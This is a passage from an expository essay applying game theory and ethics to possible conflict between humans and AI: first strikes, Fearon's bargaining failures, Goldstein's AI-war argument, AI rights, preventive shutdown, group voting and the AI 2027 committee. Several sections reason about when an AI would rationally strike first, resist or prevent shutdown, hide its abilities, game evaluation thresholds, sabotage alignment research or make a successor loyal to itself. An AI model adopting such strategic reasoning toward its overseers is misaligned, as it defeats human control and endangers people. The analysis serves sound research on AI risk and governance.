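Schelling also noticed that a side can gain by making its own surprise attacks less likely to succeed. He compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they can't do business. In the game, suppose a surprise strike by the seven would succeed only half the time and otherwise lead to the open fight, in which each side loses 6. If the AI waited while they struck, it would then lose 8 on average instead of 10, and its threshold for striking first would rise from one third to one half. The seven could achieve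 a similar effect by promising the AI notice before any shutdown. But notice would also give a hostile AI time to prevent the shutdown, so this remedy is safe only with an AI that prefers peace.

### Fearon's two causes of avoidable war

Mutual fear explains why a side might strike, but not why the two sides don't make a deal first. Fearon considers this the central puzzle about war. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so some way of dividing them should leave both better off than a fight would. Suppose two sides are equally likely to win, and a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each can expect to get 40 per cent of the original total from a war (0.5 × 0.8), so both should prefer any deal that gives each more than that.

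Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might miss such a deal. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and determination, and it may get better terms by exaggerating or concealing them. If both sides in the example think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 per cent from a war, and no deal can give both that much. They can't easily correct the mistake by talking, because a weak side would claim to be strong too. Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish on the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, who suggests that many Russians may have held the Japanese army in contempt because it deliberately hid its strength.

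His other reason is that one side may be unable to rely on the other's promises. Suppose a resource yields one unit a year for ten years. A war would destroy a fifth of each year's yield and give the winner the rest. Humanity has a 60 per cent chance of beating the AIs this year but only 20 per cent from next year on. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10, or 4.8 units, to humanity. If it waits, it can get at most this year's whole unit and then 0.16 units a year for nine years, a total of 2.44, because the AIs need to offer it no more than it could expect from fighting. An equal split every year would give each side 5 units, which is better for both than a war now. But nothing would make the AIs keep sharing equally after the first year, so humanity has a reason to attack while it is still strong.

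Fearon allows that some prizes, such as a throne, may be impossible to divide. He finds this a weaker explanation because the side that goes without can usually accept something else. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. The rivals could toss a coin for the throne, but this works only if the loser keeps the promise to accept the result.

### Goldstein's argument about AI and humanity

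In a 2025 article, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that both of Fearon's causes would be unusually strong between people and AIs. He has in mind AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, can plan around what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out much weaker AIs, which could not fight a war, and much stronger ones, which would have no need to bargain. He expects goals to conflict because companies want to build AIs that pursue goals but have no reliable way to give them the right ones. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve with more resources and independence, which people may not want AIs to have.

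A war also requires the AIs to act together. Goldstein thinks they could do so without a government, as rebels do in a civil war. The agents that worked together against Hugging Face give this view some support, although they were pursuing a test score rather than political power.

Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of a war between humans and AIs would be hard to predict. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. No earlier wars of this kind offer lessons, much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, and biological weapons that kill people would not harm an AI. If both sides were equally unsure, they might still agree on the odds and make a deal. But he expects them to disagree, because AIs may analyse evidence differently and either side may bluff. Many people may also take victory for granted because they assume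 that AIs will always be docile.

The problem with promises comes from the growth of AI abilities. Goldstein expects AIs to keep improving, sometimes in sudden jumps, and to help build still better ones. Humanity would then be in much the same position as in the ten-year example. Gradual change is less dangerous because the sides can adjust their bargain. Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. An AI would become weaker by accepting an off switch, and letting it improve itself would weaken people relative to it. He thinks compromise on such matters is unusually difficult.

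Goldstein also thinks a war would be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies often observe limits they never agreed on, such as stopping at a river or not using gas, partly because each can retaliate in kind if the other goes further. An AI might have no cities or civilians for its enemies to spare, and humans might be unable to attack its data centres without killing people who live nearby.

The weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that AIs will stay at roughly human-level power for a long time. If they pass that level in a few months, the two sides will have little time to bargain or to fight the kind of war he describes. His picture of two opposing sides is also doubtful. Governments might fight each other with AIs on both sides, and AIs with different goals might distrust one another as much as they distrust people. He replies that the structure of the game matters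 more than who is playing. That is partly right, but with several players each side can look for allies, which changes its chance of winning.

Another objection is that AIs may be much better than states at proving their intentions. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that an AI could let others inspect copies of it, or build a successor whose goal was to keep an agreement. He doubts that this would prevent every conflict. Early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could do any of this, and an AI that can make reliable promises can also make more convincing threats. Proving intentions is also harder when one side is human. The seven can't give the AI copies of themselves to inspect, and whoever replaces them next year may not feel bound by their promises.

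Humanity also has more control over the change in power than declining states usually do. Sparta couldn't stop Athens growing without a war, but people decide how quickly to build more capable AIs. Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI abilities and finding better ways to measure them, though races between developers would make any limit hard to keep. He also suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so both sides would have a border to respect. If the limits on growth worked, people would have much less reason to attack early, so his argument is more persuasive as a case for slower development than as a forecast of war.

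### Rights that make peace worth more

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib proposed another remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They would let AIs own property and make contracts, so that AIs could trade with people and would lose that trade in a war. The purpose is to protect people, and the proposal doesn't depend on AIs being conscious or having good aims.

They start from a game in which humanity and a single AI each choose once whether to attack or ignore the other. The payoffs are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

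| | Other side ignores | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 3,000 | 0 |
| Attack | 5,000 | 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. It is worse than the burglar's situation, since each side would attack even if it were sure the other wouldn't. Suppose that trade doubles the value of mutual peace to 6,000 and changes nothing else. A side that is sure the other won't attack then does better by staying peaceful, and attacking is the better choice only if the chance that the other will attack is above one half. If peace is worth 9,000, the chance has to be above 80 per cent. Trade would therefore make peace possible where war was inevitable, though mistrust could still lead to war.

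Peace has to be worth enough to both sides. If people gained a lot from trade but the AI gained only a little, the AI would still do better by attacking, and people who realised this would attack first. The AI might value trade highly while it depended on human workers to run power stations and repair data centres, but it would have less to lose once machines could do that work. An AI that could own property might also buy things that would help it in a war. It might doubt that its rights would last, too, since people could repeal them when they no longer needed its work, which makes those rights another promise of the kind Fearon worried about.

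The model treats humanity as a single player, but a company that profits from an AI's work may be happy to keep the peace while everyone else bears more of the risk. It also leaves out options between attacking and ignoring the other side, such as inspections, partial restrictions and threats. Real parties would usually deal with each other many times, which helps because a side that cheats can lose future trade. But repetition doesn't protect against a first strike that leaves the victim unable to respond, which is the case that matters most here. The proposal seems most promising for AIs that are useful to people and still need them, and least promising for an AI that could take everything at once.

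### Striking first

The question so far has been when an attack would serve a side's interests, not whether it would be right. Baliga and Sjöström call a war pre-emptive if one side starts it to forestall an immediate attack, and preventive if the aim is to stop an unfavourable shift in power. Switching off an AI that was already taking over the power grid would be pre-emptive, while switching it off because next year's version might be able to do so would be preventive. Pre-emption is easier to justify because a side that is about to attack has usually decided to, whereas a preventive strike may hit someone who would never have attacked.

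The philosopher David Luban argued in 2004 against a general permission for preventive war, mainly because of its consequences. If states could attack anyone who might become a threat, there would be more wars, and two rivals could each have grounds to attack the other. He made an exception for defence against rogue states, whose record and behaviour make a future attack likely.

Jeff McMahan holds that people lose their right not to be killed by being morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. Many soldiers who die in a preventive war have not threatened anybody and may not know whether their leaders plan an attack. Killing them is hard to justify as self-defence, though it might still be the lesser evil if enough were at stake.

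Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane are more willing to allow preventive force. They argue that someone who wrongfully exposes others to a grave risk may already have done enough to justify force against them, much as conspirators commit a crime before they carry out their plan. But because they worry that states will misjudge or invent threats, they would require a state to argue its case to an international body before using force and to answer for its conduct afterwards.

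If an AI has no moral standing, switching it off doesn't wrong it, and McMahan's objection no longer applies to it. The objection still applies to the people who would die as a result, such as the 20 million in the shut-down case, who threaten nobody. Luban's objection doesn't depend on the target having rights. If people routinely shut down any AI that might become dangerous, even an otherwise peaceful AI that wanted to continue would have reason to hide its abilities or strike early. Buchanan and Keohane's demand for accountability also still applies, because a mistaken shutdown could kill millions of people and those who ordered it might have exaggerated the threat.

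### If the AI may have moral claims

Philosophers disagree about what would give an AI moral standing. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) assumes that it requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Wrongly treating an AI as insentient may cause terrible suffering, while wrongly treating it as sentient may waste resources and hold back technology that would help others. He argues that precaution is hard to apply because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that an AI is conscious. He suggests asking whether it has states that *would* feel good or bad if it were conscious, since an AI without such states can't be sentient even if it is conscious.

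That test wouldn't settle the matter for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), who argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI agents may have wellbeing even without consciousness. On their view, these agents have beliefs and desires, and their lives may go better or worse as those desires are satisfied or frustrated, so a shutdown could harm an AI that feels nothing. Many people will find that hard to accept, but it follows fairly directly from theories on which a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants.

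McMahan's argument is relevant again if the AI may have moral standing. If there is a 5 per cent chance that an AI is hostile, a group that shuts it down has a 95 per cent chance of acting against an AI that would not have attacked. Even a hostile AI might not be morally responsible for its aims, because they came from its makers' training. On McMahan's account, it could then keep its right not to be attacked, and the group would have to justify the shutdown as a lesser evil. That would be easy if a billion lives were clearly at risk, but much harder if the danger were remote.

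The number of AIs could also matter. Counting one AI as one person would make no noticeable difference to a choice involving 20 million deaths. But suppose the AI in the shut-down case runs as 10 million separate agents, and ending each one is as bad as killing a person. Switching them off then counts as 30 million deaths, and the break-even probability rises from 1.9 to about 2.9 per cent. The group could greatly reduce this harm by storing the agents and restarting them later, which nobody can do for a soldier. A shutdown that somebody eventually reversed might be closer to a long anaesthetic than to death.

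None of this gives the AI a right to power over laboratories and supply networks. Even a person with full moral standing has no such right, so the seven would not be attacking the AI by refusing its help.

### When the group changes the odds

In the shut-down case, suppose the AI has a 1 per cent chance of turning against people if it expects them to leave it running. Leaving it on then means about 11 million expected deaths, well below the 20 million from switching it off. Now suppose the group begins preparing for a shutdown, the AI notices, and the chance rises to 5 per cent. Expected deaths from leaving it on rise to about 51 million, and switching it off becomes the better choice. The group's estimate of 5 per cent may be correct, but its own preparations would have caused most of the danger.

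Secrecy would avoid this only until the AI discovered the preparations, and an AI that ran the supply networks might well notice unusual orders for equipment. Even protective measures could alarm it. Independent vaccine factories, for example, would make people less dependent on the AI. If it wanted to keep running, it would then be the declining side, with a reason to act before the factories opened.

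The epidemic case is easier because the AI does not yet have power. Limited use might still provoke it if it resented the restrictions or expected the group to discard it afterwards, but the effect would have to be large to justify handing over full power. If full power carried a 1 per cent chance of hostile conduct, the expected toll would be about 11 million, and limited use would remain the better option unless the restrictions raised that chance above about 13.6 per cent. If full power carried a 2 per cent chance, the restrictions would have to raise it above 59 per cent. An AI that reacted so strongly to restrictions would be a poor candidate for full power anyway, since people could hardly avoid alarming it for long.

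When the seven estimate the chance of hostile conduct under each option, they should consider how the AI is likely to interpret their actions. If the epidemic leaves them time, they should also build any independent factories before giving the AI power, because it can do little to stop them until then.

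## How a group should reach the decision

So far the seven people in the epidemic case have mostly acted as a single decision-maker. In practice they would disagree about the AI, and the rule for combining their opinions can affect the decision as much as the opinions themselves.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose each of the seven has a password that would give the AI full power, and each would use it only if she thought this best for everyone. Whoever thinks most highly of the AI is the most likely to use it, and the most favourable of seven opinions is probably too favourable. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise whenever any one of several people can take a step that affects them all, even if nobody is selfish and their judgements are unbiased on average.

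The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else at the auction valued the item less. One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

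In their model, a proposal has a true value *V*, which is negative if the proposal is harmful. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with a random error and acts if her estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that somebody carries out a harmful proposal is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

When the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), a single person acts wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them acts wrongly is about 50 per cent, and with seven it is about 70 per cent.

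The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a proposal, because the decision then depends on whoever thinks worst of it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

### Counting the votes of seven

Leaving limited use aside for now, suppose each of the seven members has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging whether the AI is hostile. If the AI is hostile and any one member may hand over power, the chance that someone does is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent. If a majority is required, at least four members must make the mistake, and the chance of that is 0.27 per cent. But if the AI is benign and any one member may veto the handover, the group has a 52 per cent chance of wrongly refusing.

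The last column of the table shows the expected number of additional deaths, in millions, compared with a group that never misjudged the AI. It assumes a 10 per cent chance that the AI is hostile.

| Votes needed to hand over | Hands over to a hostile AI | Refuses a benign AI | Extra expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone may act) | 52% | Almost never | 51.1 |
| 4 (majority) | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.31 |
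| 5 | 0.018% | 2.6% | 0.46 |
| 7 (anyone may veto) | Almost never | 52% | 8.9 |

A veto is a bad default. It nearly eliminates the worse mistake, accepting a hostile AI, but the group would refuse a benign AI more than half the time, and 19 million people would die as a result of that refusal. Requiring a fifth vote is worthwhile only when the chance of hostility is above about 15 per cent.

Limited use complicates the voting. Suppose three members favour refusing, two favour limited use and two favour full power. If each votes once for her favourite, refusal wins with three votes. Yet the two who want full power would presumably rather have limited use than nothing, so four of the seven prefer limited use to refusal. Five prefer limited use to full power. The group would do better to vote on the options in pairs.

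### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. One way to offset it is for the group to share evidence and reasoning until its members agree, although they often won't.

Another method is for each person to assume, before acting, that her own estimate is the highest in the group, and to ask what the proposal would be worth if that were true. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if the proposal looks good by more than about half a standard deviation, and four people only if it looks good by more than a full one. This method works without communication, but few people could do the calculation for a real decision. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to informal descriptions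 of the unilateralist's curse as a flaw that affects every kind of agent. The objection is fair, because people who correctly allow for the curse avoid it.

The last way is for people to keep their own beliefs and defer only in how they act, or to "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting, although the seven would then be back to one person's 10 per cent error rate. A majority vote does better. When no vote is possible, a person can ask herself how a vote would probably go. Molecular biologists found another solution in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the next year.

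The main objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urn experiments and leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse partly offset this fault.

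Neither reply shows that conformity would have been better on the whole. But the record contains only acts whose damage people survived, so we can learn little from it about a step that could kill a billion people. A dissenter among the seven also has less excuse than Ellsberg did, because she can argue her case to the others before anyone acts.

### When members make the same mistake

The figure of 0.27 per cent depends on the seven members making their mistakes independently, and they probably won't. They will read the same reports, and a hostile AI that passes the test deceives all of them. Suppose each member is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the shared evidence misleads all seven, and their other errors are independent. A majority is then wrong about 5 per cent of the time, nearly twenty times as often as before. Adding more members who read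 the same reports would hardly help.

Unilateral action is less dangerous when members tend to make the same mistakes. In the same example, the chance that at least one member wrongly hands over power falls from 52 to about 35 per cent, because the mistakes more often occur together. If all seven members always made the same judgement, every voting rule would have the same 10 per cent error rate.

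Deference has a similar effect. If three members always vote with the chair, the chair controls four votes, and the majority is wrong as often as the chair is. Members can defer without being servile. Suppose they speak in turn and give each other's opinions the same weight as their own. If the first two favour handing over, the third will rationally join them even when her own evidence points the other way, and everyone after her will do the same. The group then errs about 1.3 per cent of the time, nearly five times as often as with a secret ballot.

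Discussion can spread mistakes, especially if the AI takes part, because a misleading argument that convinces one member may convince them all. But people don't always defer to others. *Risk Taking and Information Aggregation in Groups* (2014) describes an experiment in which many participants gave less weight to other people's information when it agreed with their own. That might protect a group from false consensus, but it also wastes good evidence.

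### Voters who dislike ambiguity

Voting can also fail when all members have useful evidence of their own. *Condorcet meets Ellsberg* (Ellis, 2016) studies voters who all want the same outcome but use maxmin expected utility, judging each option by its worst expected result over a range of probabilities. In one example, 101 voters choose between policies A and B, and the chance that A is right could be anything from 39 to 61 per cent. Each voter gets a private hint that is correct 60 per cent of the time. If everyone follows their hint, the right policy wins about 97.9 per cent of the time.

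Suppose a voter's hint favours A, and she thinks the chance that A is right is between 49 and 70 per cent. Her vote matters only if the other 100 split evenly, in which case their hints cancel out. The chance of a mistake could then be as high as 51 per cent if she votes for A and 70 per cent if she votes for B. She tosses a coin instead, because that makes the chance exactly 50 per cent. If everybody reasons this way, the votes carry no information and the election is no better than a coin toss. Ellis proves that in many such elections no equilibrium uses the voters' information, however many voters there are.

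Before seeing their hints, all the voters would have preferred that everyone follow the hints, since 97.9 per cent is far better than 50. Once they see them, they abandon that plan, much as people do in the urn experiments.

The seven can probably avoid this difficulty. With hints that are right 90 per cent of the time, it arises in a case like this one only if the initial range runs from below 10 to above 90 per cent. Ellis's voters also can't share evidence, and they regard the two possible mistakes as equally bad. A committee could pool its evidence before voting. But discussion also spreads mistakes, so members might share their evidence first and reveal their verdicts only in a secret ballot.

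### What groups do in experiments

Groups seem to treat ambiguity differently from individuals, though the direction of the difference depends on the setting. In *Group decisions under ambiguity*, Keck, Diecidue and Budescu (2014) had people decide alone, alone after a discussion with two others, and jointly in groups of three. Groups and individuals who had discussed the decision were more likely to be neutral about ambiguity than people who had not. Discussion reduced both attraction and aversion to vague odds. The researchers suggest that people with good arguments persuaded the rest.

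The results are different when group members can't discuss their choices. In *Are individuals more risk and ambiguity averse in a group environment*, Brunette, Cabantous and Couture (2015) gave 60 French students two series of ten choices between lotteries, one with known odds and one with vague odds. The students chose alone and again in groups of three, where they could see one another's choices but not talk. The groups decided by majority or by unanimity, with up to five attempts at agreement. In groups, students tended to accept more risk but less ambiguity. The change in attitudes to ambiguity was small, and in *Collective choices under ambiguity*, Levati, Napel and Soraperra (2017) describe it as not statistically significant.

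Levati and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 447 students in Germany. One urn offered a known 45 per cent chance of winning €20, and the other held black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Each student chose for herself and as a member of a group of three. In some groups the majority decided. In others, the computer picked one or two members at random and their choices bound everyone. The students could not communicate. The table covers the 418 whose choices were consistent.

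| How the group decided | Same attitude alone and in the group | More averse to ambiguity in the group | Less averse in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 111 | 13 | 13 |
| Two members chosen at random | 104 | 30 | 5 |
| One member chosen at random | 109 | 21 | 12 |

Majority voting made no difference overall. Students became more cautious when their choice might bind somebody who had no say, although the effect was clear only with two delegates. Levati and colleagues suspect that the students feared blame, because bad luck at known odds is easier to excuse than a bet on unknown odds. If so, the effect should have been larger with one delegate, who bears more responsibility, than with two.

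The seven resemble these delegates because they would be choosing for billions of people with no vote. They would also discuss the choice at length, and discussion pushed people the other way in Keck and colleagues' experiment. Nobody can confidently predict which effect would be stronger based on students betting €20. The experiments are more useful as a warning that a member may vote to refuse because refusal is easier to defend afterwards.

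### The committee in *AI 2027*

The best-known fictional version of such a vote is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025. An American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that does most of its research. After news leaks that Agent-4 may be misaligned, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

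The evidence against Agent-4 is suggestive but inconclusive. Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when researchers add random noise to its workings, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity often detect ideas of deception and AI takeover. Agent-3, an older model that helps monitor it, also gives warnings. But the researchers have raised false alarms before, and after quick retraining the monitors find little wrong. Going back to Agent-3 would slow the company down, and a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. If work continues, though, Agent-4 will finish building its successor within weeks.

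The story then splits into two branches. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 makes its successor loyal to itself, and the AIs gain people's trust and eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes 8–2 to slow down. Researchers cut off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, catch it lying and shut it down. They build more transparent models, and humanity survives, and a small group of people holds enormous power.

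The way the choice is set up explains much of the committee's vote. Members can picture the harm of slowing down more easily than the danger from Agent-4, and some of them run the company that would lose its lead. As in the shut-down case, the AI is already at work, so it keeps working if the committee can't decide. The evidence also settles little, since at least four members vote differently in the two branches on the same facts. Worry that OpenBrain's leaders will gain too much power tips the second vote, but it has no bearing on whether Agent-4 is hostile.

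However, *AI 2027* stipulates its outcomes. Agent-4 is misaligned in both branches, so neither shows a committee giving up its lead because of a false alarm. The scenario also assumes that a short pause will produce proof and that the United States can safely spare the time. If the proof had taken a year, slowing down might have ended badly too. *AI 2027* therefore makes it plausible that a sensible committee could vote either way, but it can't show which vote is better.

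### Racing without a common authority

A vote binds only people who accept its result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think the four might fairly exclude it from the vote, but that wouldn't stop it from acting. Similarly, if several groups each have an AI like the seven's, a careful vote in one group may only give another time to act first.

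Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models such a race between two developers of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Launching costs *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the loser gets a share *S*. Otherwise disaster costs each side *D*, whoever launched. The payoffs are

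- launching first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival launch: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Launching first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth 100 points, launching subtracts 10, a disaster subtracts 500 from each developer, and a launch has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The loser gets nothing if the launch is safe. On average, launching first is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, while letting the rival launch is worth −100. Both developers would therefore rather launch than lose, although each would get zero if nobody launched. Tan calls this situation the "suicide region". If the disaster is twice as bad, the payoffs become −130 and −200. Launching first is still better by 70, and the region is wider,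 because the prize would have to be worth more than 262.5, up from 137.5, for launching to be better than nobody launching.

A developer's belief that its own AI is safer than its rival's makes things worse. If it thinks its AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and the rival's only 70 per cent, launching first gains it an extra *D* × 0.1, or 50 when *D* is 500. It would then launch first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so the developers most afraid of disaster have the most reason to hurry, and both sides can believe that their own AI is the safer one.

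The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a developer's rival will launch at the same level of risk if the developer waits. Tan defends this assumption by saying that his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts his model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. If each developer instead thinks its rival might hold back, a worse disaster does deter launching. In the example, waiting leads to a loss of 100 if the rival launches and no loss if it doesn't, so launching is better only when the chance of a rival launch is above 30 per cent. If the disaster is twice as bad, that chance must be above 65 per cent.

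This makes expectations more important than Tan allows. He thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and he prefers remedies that alter them. A developer might put down a deposit that it would lose if it launched without independent safety certification. To correct the incentive fully, the deposit would have to be twice what the disaster would cost each side, which Tan admits nobody could pay when the disaster is global. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize, and in the example, giving the loser 47.6 per cent would be enough. He expects inspections to calm the early part of a race but to set off a sprint near the end, when the developer that is behind sees it is about to lose.

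Fear of disaster has not kept the leading developers out of the race. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement, quoted by Tan, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But according to Tan, Amodei has also argued that Anthropic must race to the frontier to have the most influence over the industry's safety standards, which is close to the reasoning behind the saviour premium. Suppose the heads of several companies went further than the statement by publicly calling for a slower pace and offering to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

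Such an appeal would be easy to make, and a company that expected to fall behind would have its own reasons for wanting everyone to slow down. The appeal could still matter if it changed what each company expected the others to do. In the example, a developer would do better to wait if it came to think its rival was only 20 per cent likely to launch, rather than 50 per cent. Evaluators could support that belief if they reported to the rivals as well as to their host company. But on Tan's account, companies would still be tempted to sprint at the end unless they also agreed to share the prize. One large company that stayed out could also keep the others expecting a launch.

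### Procedures and their costs

The seven should first agree on thresholds, before any results come in. For example, they could decide to hand over full power only if the estimated chance of hostility is below 0.72 per cent, and to refuse if it is above 54.5 per cent. Otherwise, a member who wants the AI's help could argue that 0.9 per cent is close enough. Fixed thresholds may prove too rigid, however, if the test reveals a danger that nobody considered when choosing them. The group should also keep the thresholds secret from the AI, which might otherwise aim to do just well enough to meet them.

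Separate votes on facts and values would show what the members disagree about. Each member could write down an estimate of the chance that the AI is hostile, and the group could take the median. If the estimates are 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 60 per cent, the median is 3 per cent, while the average is over 11 per cent because of the one estimate of 60. The members would then vote on how much weight to give the worst case.

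But separate votes can produce a decision that most members oppose. Suppose three of seven members think the chance of hostility is below 0.72 per cent and want to minimise expected deaths. Two agree about the chance but would guard against the worst case anyway. The other two want to minimise expected deaths but think the chance is higher. Each proposition passes by 5–2, and together they imply handing over full power, yet only three members would vote to do it. The group has to decide beforehand which result counts. Separate votes seem better when members must justify the decision to others, because the reasons then support the conclusion. But because this step is so dangerous, the seven might reasonably require a majority for the conclusion as well.

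If members write down their views and reasons before the discussion, they can later check whether seven people reached the same conclusion independently or six followed one. The group can also use a minority's reasons to decide what to watch for after it acts. But a member who knows the public will read her vote may choose whatever is easiest to excuse, out of the fear of blame that Levati and colleagues suspected. Sealing the record for some years would help reduce that fear and make it harder for the AI to find out who opposed it and try to influence them.

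Finally, the seven need to agree on a default that applies if time runs out. Without one, failing to decide has the same effect as refusing, so members who favour refusing can win by prolonging the debate while 100,000 people die each day. The group might agree that limited use begins after 15 days unless four members vote for something else. Members who prefer the default will then have a reason to stall, so the group should choose it before anyone knows which side the evidence favours. If the decision is whether to shut the AI down, delay helps those who want to leave it on, and it would also help a hostile AI.

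## Consent and the authority to impose the risk

Even if the seven people in the epidemic case agreed on the facts and voted by the best available procedure, they might still lack the right to decide, because their decision would determine whether about 8 billion other people, none of whom has a vote, live or die.

### The taxi driver's question

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether they should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1 per cent chance of death means losing about 146 days of life on average.

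Häggström compares the driver with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to release the model GPT-5. The passenger knew the odds of a crash, but nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance that GPT-5 would cause a catastrophe. Far more was also at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, had asked hardly any of the people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman a stronger duty to hold back than the driver has.

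The comparison suits a company launching a product better than it suits the seven, who could save 19 million lives. If a passenger were having a heart attack and would die waiting, the others might sensibly tell the taxi driver to jump. But he should still ask them, because a good reason for taking a risk doesn't automatically give him the right to take it with other people's lives. Häggström adds that people have a claim to be consulted even about an AI that works as intended, since it could disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

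### A veto for everyone

In medicine, doctors must normally explain a treatment and get the patient's agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this doctrine became dominant during the twentieth century, replacing an ethos of trusting doctors' decisions. Under the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on people, a research subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Requiring consent is workable in medicine because one patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it.

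Nobody could opt out of an AI that ran the world's laboratories and supply networks. *Informed Consent Out of Context* (Hansson 2006) argues that attempts to extend informed consent to engineering, land-use planning and business management have failed. As Häggström reports Hansson's reasoning, if everyone affected has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead. Anything less "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so Hansson thinks the term "informed consent" is inappropriate for it.

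Giving everyone a veto would stop even a project that almost nobody opposed. If each of 8 billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, the seven should expect eight objectors, and the chance of having none would be about one in 3,000.

In the epidemic case, people who feared the AI could veto its use, but people who expected to die in the epidemic could veto doing without it. Someone would object to limited use as well. The seven would then have no permissible option, unless refusing to use the AI needs nobody's consent.

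### Whether refusal needs consent

In *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, answered the complaint that nobody gave companies the right to release chatbots. He replied that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or cars either, and he asked what right anyone would have to take AI away now.

His historical point is weak, because no model of car could have killed everyone. His question about taking AI away is harder to answer, since the 20 million people who will die in the epidemic have not agreed to let it run its course.

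One answer relies on the distinction between causing and allowing harm. A swimmer may decline to attempt a dangerous rescue without asking the drowning person's permission, so perhaps the seven may decline to use the AI. But the seven control the only access to it, so if patients wanted to use it themselves, the seven would be stopping them, like a bystander who holds back a willing rescuer. The bystander may have a good reason, such as danger to people on the shore, but he still owes the drowning person an explanation.

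Refusal therefore seems to need a justification that the likely victims of the epidemic could accept, though not their individual permission. If the seven hold a referendum, the ballot should list all three options with the possible deaths under each, because asking only "Do you consent to the AI?" would hide the deaths that could follow a no vote.

### Majority and hypothetical consent

Häggström accepts that medical consent does not suit such large projects, but insists that AI companies need democratic consent from the population. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and says "we have none of this". In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

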